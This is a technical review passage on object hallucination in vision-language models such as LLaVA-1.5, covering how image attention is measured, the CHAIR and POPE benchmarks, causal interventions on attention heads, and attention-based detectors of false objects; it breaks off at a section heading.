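# Attention heads that read the image in vision-language models, and interventions on them against hallucination

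## How a vision-language model reads an image, and how false objects are counted

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use these models to caption photographs and answer questions about them. Sometimes the reply names an object that is not in the image. For example, a model might describe a woman on the phone as sitting on a bench when there is no bench. Researchers call this error object hallucination, and the bench is a false object. Many researchers look for the source of the error in attention heads, the units in the network that copy information from earlier positions in the input to the current one. Some try to reduce the error by changing particular heads.

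A head can attend to the image without the model using what the head copies from it. Changing a head can also alter the answer even when the model does not normally depend on that head. These distinctions are easy to miss, and drawing them requires some detail about how the model works.

### From pixels to words

Much of the research uses one model, LLaVA-1.5, from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connector translates those vectors into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer.

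In the 7-billion-parameter version, the encoder is CLIP, a network already trained to match images with text. It divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. According to *Imp* (2024), it outputs a sequence of 576 vectors, one for each patch. The connector, a small two-layer network, converts each vector to the length of a word embedding, the vector by which a language model represents a word. The 576 converted vectors are the image tokens. They join the embeddings of the user's prompt in a single sequence. The language model, Vicuna-7B, then produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, adding each new token to the sequence before it predicts the next. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the encoder has 24 layers and Vicuna-7B has 32.

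The language model receives image tokens in the same sequence as the word tokens, and only attention can carry their content to the position where the model predicts a word. Vicuna was already a trained text model before it received any images, so it has a language prior, a tendency to predict words from the preceding text alone.

The number of image tokens is a design choice. In *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576, with MiniGPT-4, whose connector passes on only 32. The same share of attention on the image is therefore spread over far more tokens in LLaVA-1.5 than in MiniGPT-4.

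### What one attention head computes

Each of Vicuna's 32 layers contains an attention module with 32 heads, followed by a multi-layer perceptron, a block that processes each position separately. That makes 1,024 heads in all. Both blocks add their output to the vector that the position already holds. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, write the operation of a single head as

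$$\text{head}(Z)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,\qquad Q=ZW_Q,\quad K=ZW_K,\quad V=ZW_V.$$

Here $Z$ holds one vector for each token in the sequence, and the head's three learned matrices $W$ turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every token up to that point and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is 128 in this model. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1; a score one unit higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. The layer then concatenates the outputs of its 32 heads, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the position's vector.

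An invented example shows what one row of attention weights contains. The model has written "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a" and is predicting the next word. For simplicity, the sequence has only seven tokens, and each token's value is a single number that measures how much the token pushes the model toward "bench".

| Token | Group | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
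| patch with the phone | image | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| patch with the face | image | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| patch of blank wall | image | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| "describe" | prompt | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.030 |
| "image" | prompt | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| "woman" | generated text | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| "sitting" | generated text | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.600 |

The weights on the image add up to 0.50, those on the prompt to 0.20 and those on the generated text to 0.30. The first sum is the head's image attention, which Jiang and colleagues call the visual attention ratio. Although half of the head's attention is on the image, the image supplies only 0.055, or 7%, of the head's total push of 0.745 toward "bench", while the word "sitting" supplies 80%.

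The blank wall gets the largest weight in the row but contributes almost nothing. Real models have tokens like this in both text and image, called attention sinks. Yang and colleagues leave the system tokens at the start of the input out of their attention sums for this reason. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) cautions that attention weights are not guaranteed to be faithful explanations of behavior. The gap between the third and fifth columns of the table illustrates this problem.

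### Counting false objects in captions

The usual measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced for an earlier generation of captioning systems. It relies on COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators outlined the objects of 80 categories and for which they also wrote reference captions. CHAIR gives two numbers:

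$$\text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{false object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with a false object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

A program splits the caption into words, makes them singular and looks them up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. Compounds need special rules so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. An object counts as real if it appears in either COCO's object outlines or a reference caption. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because COCO has a category "dining table", while people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables. Using only one source made the measured hallucination rate too high.

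The woman on the bench comes from their paper, where an automatic captioner wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The program finds three objects (person, cell phone and bench), and the bench is false. For this caption alone, CHAIR_I is 1/3 and CHAIR_S is 1. A second system wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone. Together, the two captions have five object mentions, one of them false, so CHAIR_I is 0.20 and CHAIR_S is 0.50.

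The second caption contains no false objects partly because it names fewer objects. *OVFact* (2025) notes that a caption that names no objects gets a perfect CHAIR score. Careful studies therefore add object recall, the share of the true objects that the captions mention. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) sums recall over the whole set of images and combines it with precision, defined as 1 − CHAIR_I, into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose that the photograph of the woman also contains a handbag and a chair. Both captions then mention two of the four true objects, so their recall is 0.50. The first has a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.57, and the second has a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

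CHAIR has three defects. It checks captions against a fixed list of objects, so it doesn't count an invented lamp, because COCO has no lamp category. It also ignores context. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had to filter out the word "orange", which the program counted as the fruit when captions meant the color. Finally, the annotations are incomplete. As *CONCOR* (2026) notes, a model can lose points for correctly naming an object that no annotator marked. Omission seems to be the typical error in such labels. In Pascal VOC, another labeled image dataset, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 1,835 missing boxes in the training images against 29 wrong category labels. Only 597 of the missing boxes are for objects of 40 pixels or more, so a model that names small things in the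 background is the most likely to lose points unfairly.

CHAIR scores also depend on the prompt. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original LLaVA had a CHAIR_S of 32.7% when prompted for "a short caption" and 62.7% when prompted for "a brief description", which produced captions about 40% longer. The change of wording even reversed the order of two models on CHAIR_I. A CHAIR score is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt and the caption length.

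### Asking yes or no

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a test that avoids parsing captions. It consists of six questions about each of 500 COCO images, such as "Is there a car in the image?", and the correct answer to half of them is yes. Its three versions differ in how the absent objects for the "no" questions are chosen. The random version uses any absent object, the popular version uses those most frequent in the collection, and the adversarial version uses those that most often occur together with the objects in the image. Li and colleagues had found that about half of the false objects in the captions they studied belonged to the ten most common COCO categories, which explains why the popular and adversarial versions are harder.

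The main score is again F1, calculated over the yes/no answers. A model that always says yes already scores 66.7, because it finds every true object and is right half the time. The original LLaVA said yes to at least 95% of the questions and scored between 67 and 69. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.3 on the random version, 86.1 on the popular one and 84.2 on the adversarial one.

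POPE scores vary less than CHAIR scores when the prompt is reworded. Across four phrasings, LLaVA's F1 on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 for its CHAIR_I. But POPE also takes its labels from COCO. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabeled all 500 images by hand and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were unclear, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth among 17 models. Many models also answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly. Gains of a point or two on POPE, which many papers report, are smaller than the error in its labels.

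### Three tests of cause

Researchers cannot tell from any of these scores, or from attention weights alone, which part of the network produced a false object. They therefore intervene on the network and observe the output. There are three main ways to do this.

Ablation replaces the output of a component, such as one head, with zero or with its average over many inputs. The effect is the probability of a word in the intact model minus its probability in the altered one. In the table above, ablating the head with zero removes its full push of 0.745 toward "bench", whichever tokens that push came from. Some researchers prefer the average because zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training. Yang and colleagues tried both and got similar results.

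Attention knockout is narrower. It blocks attention from chosen positions to chosen tokens, such as from the word being written to all image tokens, by setting those scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The weights on the remaining tokens then grow, because they must still sum to 1. Blocking the image tokens therefore also increases the weight on text. For example, blocking the three image patches in the table doubles the weight on "sitting" to 0.40 and raises the push toward "bench" from 0.745 to 1.38.

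Activation patching involves running the model twice, for example on a photograph with a bench and on the same scene without it, and copying an internal state, such as the output of one head, from the first run into the second. If "bench" becomes more probable, that state carries enough information to shift the answer. This does not show that the model needs the head, since other heads may carry the same information. Ablation can also make a head that the model normally uses look dispensable, because other heads make up for its loss.

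### Which models, and how often they err

All three tests require access to the inside of the network, and so does just reading the attention weights. Models offered only through a website or a programming interface return text and at most some word probabilities. Researchers therefore use models whose weights anyone can download, mostly ones with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

How much these models hallucinate has changed since 2023. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, ICML 2026), which presents a detector for false objects, measured hallucination in five of these models without any correction. It used 500 COCO images, the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." and greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

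| Model | Year | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | 51.6 | 15.2 | 75.1 |
| Shikra | 2023 | 53.0 | 15.9 | 72.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2023 | 30.6 | 9.8 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2025 | 24.8 | 8.0 | 74.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 2025 | 31.6 | 8.7 | 74.5 |

Qwen3-VL names a false object in a quarter of its captions, while LLaVA-1.5 does so in half. If the F1 column combines recall with 1 − CHAIR_I here too, recall is about 67% for LLaVA-1.5 and 63% for Qwen3-VL, so Qwen3-VL also names slightly fewer of the true objects. On the same assumption, recall is 56% for MiniGPT-4, which has a slightly lower CHAIR_S than InternVL3.5.

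The gap is smaller in the data from Chen and colleagues, who scored only the first mention of each object and so left out the many repeated mentions of true ones. The random baseline in their detection results equals the share of false objects, which is 25.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 20.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google. So newer open models do hallucinate less, but how much less depends on the counting rule.

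Much of the evidence about attention heads and hallucination still comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. Zohrabi and colleagues list the reliance on older models, which have higher error rates, among the weaknesses of earlier evaluations. A method that halves the false objects in LLaVA-1.5 starts from a higher error rate than Qwen3-VL's, and a head found in LLaVA-1.5 cannot be assumed to have a counterpart in another model until someone finds one.

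## Attention to the image falls as the answer grows longer

A head's attention weights sum to 1 at every position, so the words a model has already written compete with the image for attention when the model predicts the next word. Over a long caption, the image's share of attention drops and false objects become more common. Many researchers infer that the drop causes the false objects, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for either trend.

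### Measuring the decline

An early measurement looked at the model's output rather than its attention. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, took captions that an early version of LLaVA had written for COCO images. At each position they compared the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the image, using the Hellinger distance:

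$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of word $i$ with and without the image. The distance is 0 if the image makes no difference and 1 if the two distributions have no word in common. On average, the distance shrank as the caption grew, while the number of hallucinated objects rose. Favero and colleagues call this a fading memory of the image.

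A small distance between the predictions with and without the image isn't always a fault. A model without the image also completes "Peanut bu" as "Peanut butter". Once a caption has listed the contents of a kitchen, the word "kitchen" is likely with or without the picture, because the earlier words already reflect the image. The distance would therefore shrink somewhat as the answer grows, even in a model that used the image perfectly.

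Zohrabi and colleagues cite PAI, a 2024 method for raising attention to the image, as an earlier report of the same decline in attention itself. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured attention as LLaVA-1.5 wrote 3,000 captions for images from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with very detailed descriptions. The share of attention on image tokens dropped sharply as the caption grew, and the share on text rose correspondingly.

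Zohrabi and colleagues measured attention only at object words, in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO images. They averaged over all heads in layers 5 to 18 and over the 20 image patches that drew the most attention, so their curve shows peak image attention rather than the total. The curve falls for both correctly named and hallucinated objects. Some of the decline may come from repeated mentions of an object, which draw less image attention than first mentions and always come later. Both teams plot the decline without giving a rate, so its steepness is hard to compare across studies.

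Reasoning models write a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so far more text separates the image from the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) reports that less than 0.04 of the attention from the final answer's words goes to the image, and far more goes to the chain. That comparison excludes the system and instruction tokens. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking on mathematical and logical problems.

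*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a reasoning model gave the image less attention than its non-reasoning counterpart did, especially in deeper layers, and gave the user's instruction more. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also reports less image attention in reasoning models than in their base models. Training for reasoning changed the models' weights as well as the length of their answers, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of a longer answer.

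### Dilution or changed scores

The share could fall even if no head changed how it scores the image. Before the softmax divides, it exponentiates every score and adds up the results. Suppose that the image tokens contribute a total of 40 to this sum and each text token contributes 1. With $n$ text tokens, the image share is

$$\frac{40}{40+n}.$$

The image's share of attention is 0.40 with 60 text tokens, 0.13 with 260, and 0.04 with 960, which a reasoning model can easily write. Every score stays the same, so the drop comes only from dilution by the added text tokens.

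The scores themselves might also change as the text grows, because a head's queries might match the image keys less well or the text keys better. In the example, with the text held at 60 tokens, the share would drop from 0.40 to 0.13 only if every image score fell by about 1.5. Such a change would mean the head had begun to select different content, whereas a diluted head still ranks the image patches as it did before.

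The image's share of attention depends on the tokens' exponentiated scores, not on the number of tokens. Jung and colleagues argue that dilution cannot be the whole explanation because image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, but that does not follow. In the example, LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens could contribute about 0.07 each, and 200 new text tokens would still cut the image share by two-thirds.

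The raw scores at each position would show whether image attention falls through dilution or because the scores change, but the published curves show weights after the softmax. Some ratios of these weights can still separate the two causes. Dilution by new text multiplies the weights of all earlier tokens by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio of image attention to instruction attention or the ratio between any two image patches. If either ratio changes, some scores must have changed. Researchers could also multiply the ratio of total image attention to total text attention by the number of text tokens. Under pure dilution this product stays constant, and in the example it is 40 at both lengths.

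Liu and colleagues made a reasoning model write longer chains and found that attention to the image fell while attention to the instruction rose. If the added tokens had only diluted attention, both would have fallen. But they lengthened the chains by adding a vector to the hidden states in every layer, computed as the average difference between long and short chains. Since heads compute their queries from those hidden states, the vector may have shifted attention directly, regardless of chain length. They also show the shift in heatmaps, such as one for a question about whether the picture contains a gray wall, and do not measure how it grows with each added token.

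Jung and colleagues mapped how attention was distributed among image patches, rescaling the weights within the image to remove any change in the total. Early in a caption, attention lay on the objects the text was describing. Later it moved toward unrelated patches, often the same ones at every step. Dilution does not change the ratios between patches, so some scores must have changed. However, the evidence consists of example images, and a caption usually moves from the main subject to vaguer remarks about the scene, for which no patch is clearly the right one.

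Every new text token takes some positive attention weight, which is bound to dilute the image's share. A change in attention scores probably adds to the decline, but none of these studies measured how much each contributes. Neither the curves from Zohrabi and colleagues nor the output distance that Favero and colleagues used can separate the two effects.

### False objects in longer captions

The link between answer length and hallucinated objects is easier to measure. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* reports scores for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on 400 COCO images at three limits on generated tokens.

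| Token limit | Average words | CHAIR_S (95% interval) | CHAIR_I (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0 (23.8–32.3) | 10.7 (8.6–12.7) |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5 (31.8–41.3) | 13.8 (11.6–16.0) |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3 (46.5–56.0) | 17.9 (15.7–20.4) |

CHAIR_S would rise with length even if the model made errors at a constant rate, because a longer caption has more chances to include one. CHAIR_I would not, so its rise is more informative. Because the model decoded greedily, the shorter caption is the beginning of the longer one. If the number of object mentions grows in proportion to the number of words, about 28% of the mentions in the last 35 words are false, compared with 11% in the first 50, so the average in the table understates the error rate at the end of a caption.

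False objects may become more common later in a caption because attention to the image fades, or because earlier errors lead to later ones. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, also found more false objects and fewer true ones toward the end of captions. When they removed the false objects from the second sentence and let the model continue, the later sentences contained fewer false objects and more true ones than under greedy decoding. Removing false objects from the third sentence had a similar effect. Correcting one sentence hardly changes the amount of text between the image and the next word, so dilution of attention by longer text cannot account for the improvement. The content of the preceding text matters as well as its length. However, Peng and colleagues did not measure attention, and the corrected text may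 also have changed where the heads attended.

A simpler explanation is that the model runs out of obvious things to name. Once it has described the cat and the bed, it can stop, repeat itself or move on to small and uncertain objects. Errors would then rise toward the end even if attention to the image stayed constant. Answers do mention fewer real objects as they go on, but this is consistent with all three explanations.

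Reasoning chains provide some evidence that errors spread through text. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* reports a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in the chain and in the answer. *Seeing Through the Chain* finds that chains without hallucinations almost always lead to answers without them. Even these chains put a lot of text between the image and the answer, so distance from the image does not seem to be enough to cause an error. However, easy images may produce both chains without hallucinations and correct answers, which would explain part of the pattern.

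Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rises and then falls as the reasoning chain grows, on both perception questions and reasoning problems. If falling attention were the dominant effect, accuracy should drop steadily. Accuracy on perception questions was highest with short or moderate chains, and chains emptied of content lowered accuracy on both kinds of task. Among the six 7-billion-parameter models in their results, the two that wrote the longest chains on perception questions, averaging 163 and 188 tokens, also had the lowest accuracy on them, 55.7% and 59.2%. But those two were also the only ones fine-tuned on examples before reinforcement learning. The other four had only reinforcement learning, so the training method could explain the gap as well as chain length does.

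Zohrabi and colleagues also found direct evidence against the idea that low image attention produces false objects. When they compared words at the same position in the caption, image attention was at least as high for false objects as for true ones at most positions.

### Blocking the image entirely

Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, used an attention knockout to test whether LLaVA-1.5-7B needs to read the image while it writes. Following an earlier experiment by Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, they blocked all attention from output tokens to image tokens. Prompt tokens could still attend to the image, and output tokens could still attend to the prompt.

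| Measure | Intact | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| POPE accuracy, popular | 83.7 | 82.0 |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial | 80.9 | 79.7 |
| CHAIR_S | 52.2 | 62.4 |
| CHAIR_I | 14.6 | 32.4 |

The model barely needed the blocked connection to answer yes or no. In captions, the share of false object mentions more than doubled.

The difference makes sense given the order of the tokens. In a POPE question such as "Is there a car in the image?", the word "car" comes after the image tokens. Heads at that word can gather evidence about a car from the image, and the position that produces the answer can then get that evidence from the question tokens without attending to the image. A caption prompt such as "Please describe this image in detail" names no object to check. Its tokens can carry information about the scene, but the model must still determine whether many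 particular objects are present while it writes.

Some information clearly got through the prompt, since about two-thirds of the object mentions in the blocked captions were still correct. Some of these may have come from the language prior, because a guess that a photograph contains a person is often right.

A POPE answer also needs only one prediction, so the model has no long text of its own to draw attention away from the image. Favero and colleagues therefore expected fading to matter little on POPE, but they still found a noticeable effect from the prompt text between the image and the answer.

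The small drop on POPE (one to two points) suggests that Qian and colleagues blocked the last position of the prompt as well as the generated tokens. The model predicts "yes" or "no" from that position, so a block that began with the first generated token would not have changed the prediction.

The knockout shows that direct access to the image helps LLaVA-1.5 write accurate captions. It doesn't show that the gradual decline in attention causes the false objects at the end of captions. The knockout blocks all attention to the image from the first word, while the decline only reduces the image's share of attention later in the caption. Going from a small share to none may have a much greater effect than going from a large share to a small one.

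Blocking the image and diluting attention with more text also have opposite effects on the weight of each existing text token. In the example with 60 text tokens, each has a weight of 0.010. Blocking the image raises that weight to 0.017, while adding 200 tokens lowers it to 0.003. Some of the extra false objects may come from the added weight that blocking gives to individual words.

A better test would keep the text the same and change attention to the image by as much as it naturally declines. Researchers could lower the image's attention scores early in a caption until its share of attention matched the later level, or restore the early share near the end, and count the hallucinated objects in each case.

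Favero and colleagues tried something related on the output side. Their method, M3ID, runs the model with and without the image and strengthens the difference more and more as the caption grows:

$$\hat{l}=l_c+\frac{1-\gamma_t}{\gamma_t}\,(l_c-l_u),\qquad \gamma_t=e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Here $l_c$ and $l_u$ are the log probabilities of the next word with and without the image, $t$ is the word's position, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the method assumes the image's influence fades. With $\lambda=0.02$, the extra weight on the difference is 0.22 at token 10 and 6.4 at token 100. The method skips the correction when the model is confident of the next word.

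In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, M3ID lowered CHAIR_I from 8.1 to 5.9 and CHAIR_S from 17.5 to 13.8, while recall rose from 53.3% to 55.1%. Contrastive decoding, a related method whose correction does not grow with position, reached 6.3 and 14.8 with about the same recall, so most of the gain came without any adjustment for length. M3ID scored 0.4 points lower than contrastive decoding on CHAIR_I and 1.0 lower on CHAIR_S, but Favero and colleagues give no error ranges for these scores. Setting M3ID to assume faster fading ($\lambda=0.1$) cut recall to 45.5% and raised CHAIR_I to 7.2.

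## Detecting a false object from attention to the image

If a false object comes from the language prior, the model should attend less to the image when naming it than when naming an object that is really there. A program could then find false objects without reference labels by flagging the object words with low image attention. Several groups have built detectors on this idea. The best ones work well, but this argument does not fully explain why.

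Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false object as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on where the detector sets its cutoff or on how common false objects are.

### Image attention in the middle layers

Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO images and collected 4,397 true and 1,842 false object words. For each word they took every head's visual attention ratio (VAR), its total image attention. They averaged this ratio over the 32 heads of a layer and added up layers 5 to 18:

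$$\text{SVAR}_{5\text{–}18}=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{32}\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}.$$

Jiang and colleagues chose these layers because the heads there attend strongly to the image, but the image tokens do not yet resemble the words for what they show. They think image content moves to the object word at this stage, before layers 19 to 26 interpret it.

The score, summed over 14 layers, averaged 1.70 for true objects and 1.25 for false ones, which is an average image share of about 12% and 9% per layer. True objects also had the higher share in three other models, though in Shikra the difference was only about 53% against 49%. The summed score detected false objects with an AUROC of about 74%.

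The 90.19% that Zohrabi and colleagues cite for this work comes from a second detector. For this one, Jiang and colleagues gave a small neural network the separate ratios of all 448 heads in layers 5 to 18, rather than averaging across heads. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The choice of layers made little difference: the network reached 89.57% with layers 0 to 4 alone, 87.34% with layers 19 to 26, and 90.28% with all 32 layers.

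Most of the useful information therefore lies in the differences between heads, which are lost in the summed score. A trained network can give opposite weights to heads that behave oppositely. It can also pick up anything else that attention weights reflect, such as a word's position in the caption.

### Position and repetition reverse the comparison

The averages of 1.70 and 1.25 include words from every part of the caption. Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and false objects tend to come late. So false objects would have a lower average even if the model attended to the image equally for true and false objects at the same position.

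The effect can be strong enough to reverse a comparison, as these invented numbers show.

| Objects | Image attention early | Image attention late | Share that come early | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| False | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

The average for true objects is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26, and for false ones 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16. False objects get more image attention than true ones both early and late, yet their average is much lower, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

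The same reversal appears in the data of Zohrabi and colleagues. At most positions, false objects drew at least as much image attention as true ones, but true objects had a higher average when the researchers pooled all positions.

Repetition is a second confounder. Models attend less to the image when they repeat an object than when they first mention it, and they repeat true objects far more often than false ones. At any given position, a larger share of the true objects are therefore repeats, which lowers their average attention to the image. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the gap between true and false objects nearly vanished.

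To extend the example, suppose that every early first mention gets 0.32 and every early repeat gets 0.22, whether or not the object is real. If all the early false objects are first mentions and a fifth of the early true ones are repeats, the averages are 0.32 for false objects and 0.30 for true ones, as in the table. Whether the object is real has no effect on attention in this example, but position makes true objects appear to get more attention, while repetition makes false objects appear to get more.

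This is a serious objection to the summed score, but not a conclusive one, because Zohrabi and colleagues measured peak attention, while Jiang and colleagues summed attention over all 576 patches. A word whose attention is spread thinly over the whole image has a high total and a low peak, so the two measures could behave differently.

The repetition effect may also be weaker in Jiang and colleagues' data. False objects made up 29.5% of the words in their detection set, but only 15.6% of the mentions in their CHAIR_I measurement of the same model on other images. Leaving out repeated mentions would raise the share of false objects, because most repeats are of true objects. If Jiang and colleagues left out repeats, repetition cannot explain the gap they found, although position still can.

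Averaging over heads can also hide differences in both directions. For first mentions, Zohrabi and colleagues found almost no difference in image attention between true and false objects in the first ten layers. In the last ten layers, false objects sometimes received more attention than true ones.

### A balanced classifier and a prior

Position and repetition predict false objects well, so a detector should use them. But a single network trained on all the inputs at once may rely on these easy cues and learn little from attention. HaloProbe uses two networks to avoid this.

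The main classifier receives 4,102 numbers for each object word. Of these, 4,096 come from LLaVA's 1,024 heads. For each head, the classifier gets the average attention on the 20 most attended patches and the entropy of that attention, which measures how evenly it is spread, at both the step that predicts the word and the step after it. The other six numbers are the word's position, its repetition count, whether it is a first mention, and three measures of the model's confidence.

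Before training this classifier, Zohrabi and colleagues balance the data so that true and false objects are equally common at each combination of position and repetition in the caption. For example, if 90% of the objects mentioned once near the start of a caption are true, they resample the false ones until those make up half of that group. The classifier then can't use position and repetition alone to tell true objects from false ones, so it has to rely on the attention weights and confidence scores.

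A second, much smaller network sees only position and repetition count. It learns from the original, unbalanced data how often such an object is true, and this estimate serves as the prior. If $f$ is the balanced classifier's probability that the object is true and $g$ is the prior, the combined probability is

$$p(\text{true})=\frac{f\,g}{f\,g+(1-f)(1-g)}.$$

The formula is Bayes' rule. Because the classifier was trained on balanced data, $f/(1-f)$ is how many times more likely the attention and confidence readings are for a true object than for a false one at that position and repetition count. Multiplying it by the prior odds, $g/(1-g)$, gives the final odds that the object is true.

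Suppose the readings count slightly against an object, with $f=0.40$. Early in the caption, where the prior might be 0.90, the combined probability that the object is real is 0.86. Late in the caption, with a prior of 0.60, it is 0.50. With the same reading, the detector would keep the first object and leave the second undecided.

HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 93.5% on LLaVA-1.5, 91.8% on Shikra and 93.6% on MiniGPT-4.

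### Which inputs carry the signal

Zohrabi and colleagues removed parts of HaloProbe in two experiments on LLaVA-1.5. They first measured how well it detected false objects. In the other experiment, they used the detector to choose between candidate captions, or to mark objects for another language model to delete, and counted the false objects that remained. The CHAIR scores below are averages over three versions of this mitigation.

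| Version of HaloProbe | Detection AUROC | CHAIR_S after mitigation | CHAIR_I after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.5 | 19.4 | 5.5 |
| Without per-head attention | 82.8 | 22.0 | 7.0 |
| Without position and repetition | 92.1 | 36.1 | 10.1 |
| Without balancing and prior | 92.2 | 25.8 | 7.1 |

In the detection experiment, removing per-head attention hurts performance the most, while removing position and repetition has almost no effect. In the mitigation experiment, removing position and repetition hurts more than removing per-head attention.

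The likely reason is that CHAIR does not penalize deleting true objects. Without attention, the detector's accuracy was 84.4%. A detector with no useful inputs scored 84.6% in the same experiment, essentially by calling every object true. A detector no more accurate than that must wrongly flag at least one true object for every false object it catches. If the mitigation experiment used the same detector, it also deleted many correct mentions in reaching its low CHAIR_S. The CHAIR ablation includes no recall or F1 score that would show this loss, so the detection column is better evidence of what each input contributes.

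In the detection experiment, the detector reached 81.7% with only position, repetition and first mention as inputs, none of which requires looking inside the model. That is higher than the 74% reached by Jiang and colleagues' summed attention score, although the two figures come from different samples.

Per-head attention could itself simply measure position, so Zohrabi and colleagues balanced the test data by position. The main classifier's AUROC fell from about 92% to 88%, whether or not they had also balanced the training data. Position therefore explains some of the classifier's performance, but not most of it. Repetition may explain some of the rest, because the test set was balanced only by position.

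A harder test used only false objects from near the beginning of captions and true objects from near the end, the reverse of the usual pattern. HaloProbe's accuracy was 62.3%, against 52.7% for a network trained in the ordinary way. Separating the prior from the other evidence helps when the usual pattern fails, but the detector is still not much better than guessing.

### Scores copied from other samples

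Zohrabi and colleagues describe HaloProbe as the new state of the art because it beat four earlier detectors. They copied those detectors' scores from earlier papers instead of running the detectors themselves, and argued that all the test images came from the same distribution.

Three of the four scores came from 200 COCO images that other researchers had selected because they induce hallucination. Detection can be easier or harder on such images than on ordinary ones, and false objects are much more common with them, which changes accuracy, precision and F1. These three scores are therefore weak evidence of how the detectors would rank on HaloProbe's data.

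The fourth comparison, with the per-head network of Jiang and colleagues, is closer but still uneven because the two methods were tested on different data. HaloProbe's accuracy was 90.0% and the network's was 84.46%. But calling every object true would score about 84% on HaloProbe's data and about 70% on the network's, so HaloProbe gained about 6 points over that baseline and the network about 14.

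The recall figures, 95.8% for HaloProbe and 72.34% for the earlier network, measure different things. HaloProbe's figure is the share of true objects it recognizes. The earlier network's figure must be the share of false objects it catches, because a network that recognized only 72% of the true objects in that data could not reach 84% accuracy. HaloProbe's precision and accuracy imply that it catches roughly 60% of false objects at its chosen cutoff. It also flags fewer true objects by mistake, so catching fewer false ones does not make it the worse detector.

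AUROC avoids both problems, and HaloProbe scores higher on it, 93.5% to 90.19%. But the two scores come from different samples, and a test set with many repeated true objects may be easier than one with few, so a gap of three points is weak evidence that HaloProbe is better.

### New tests on the same data

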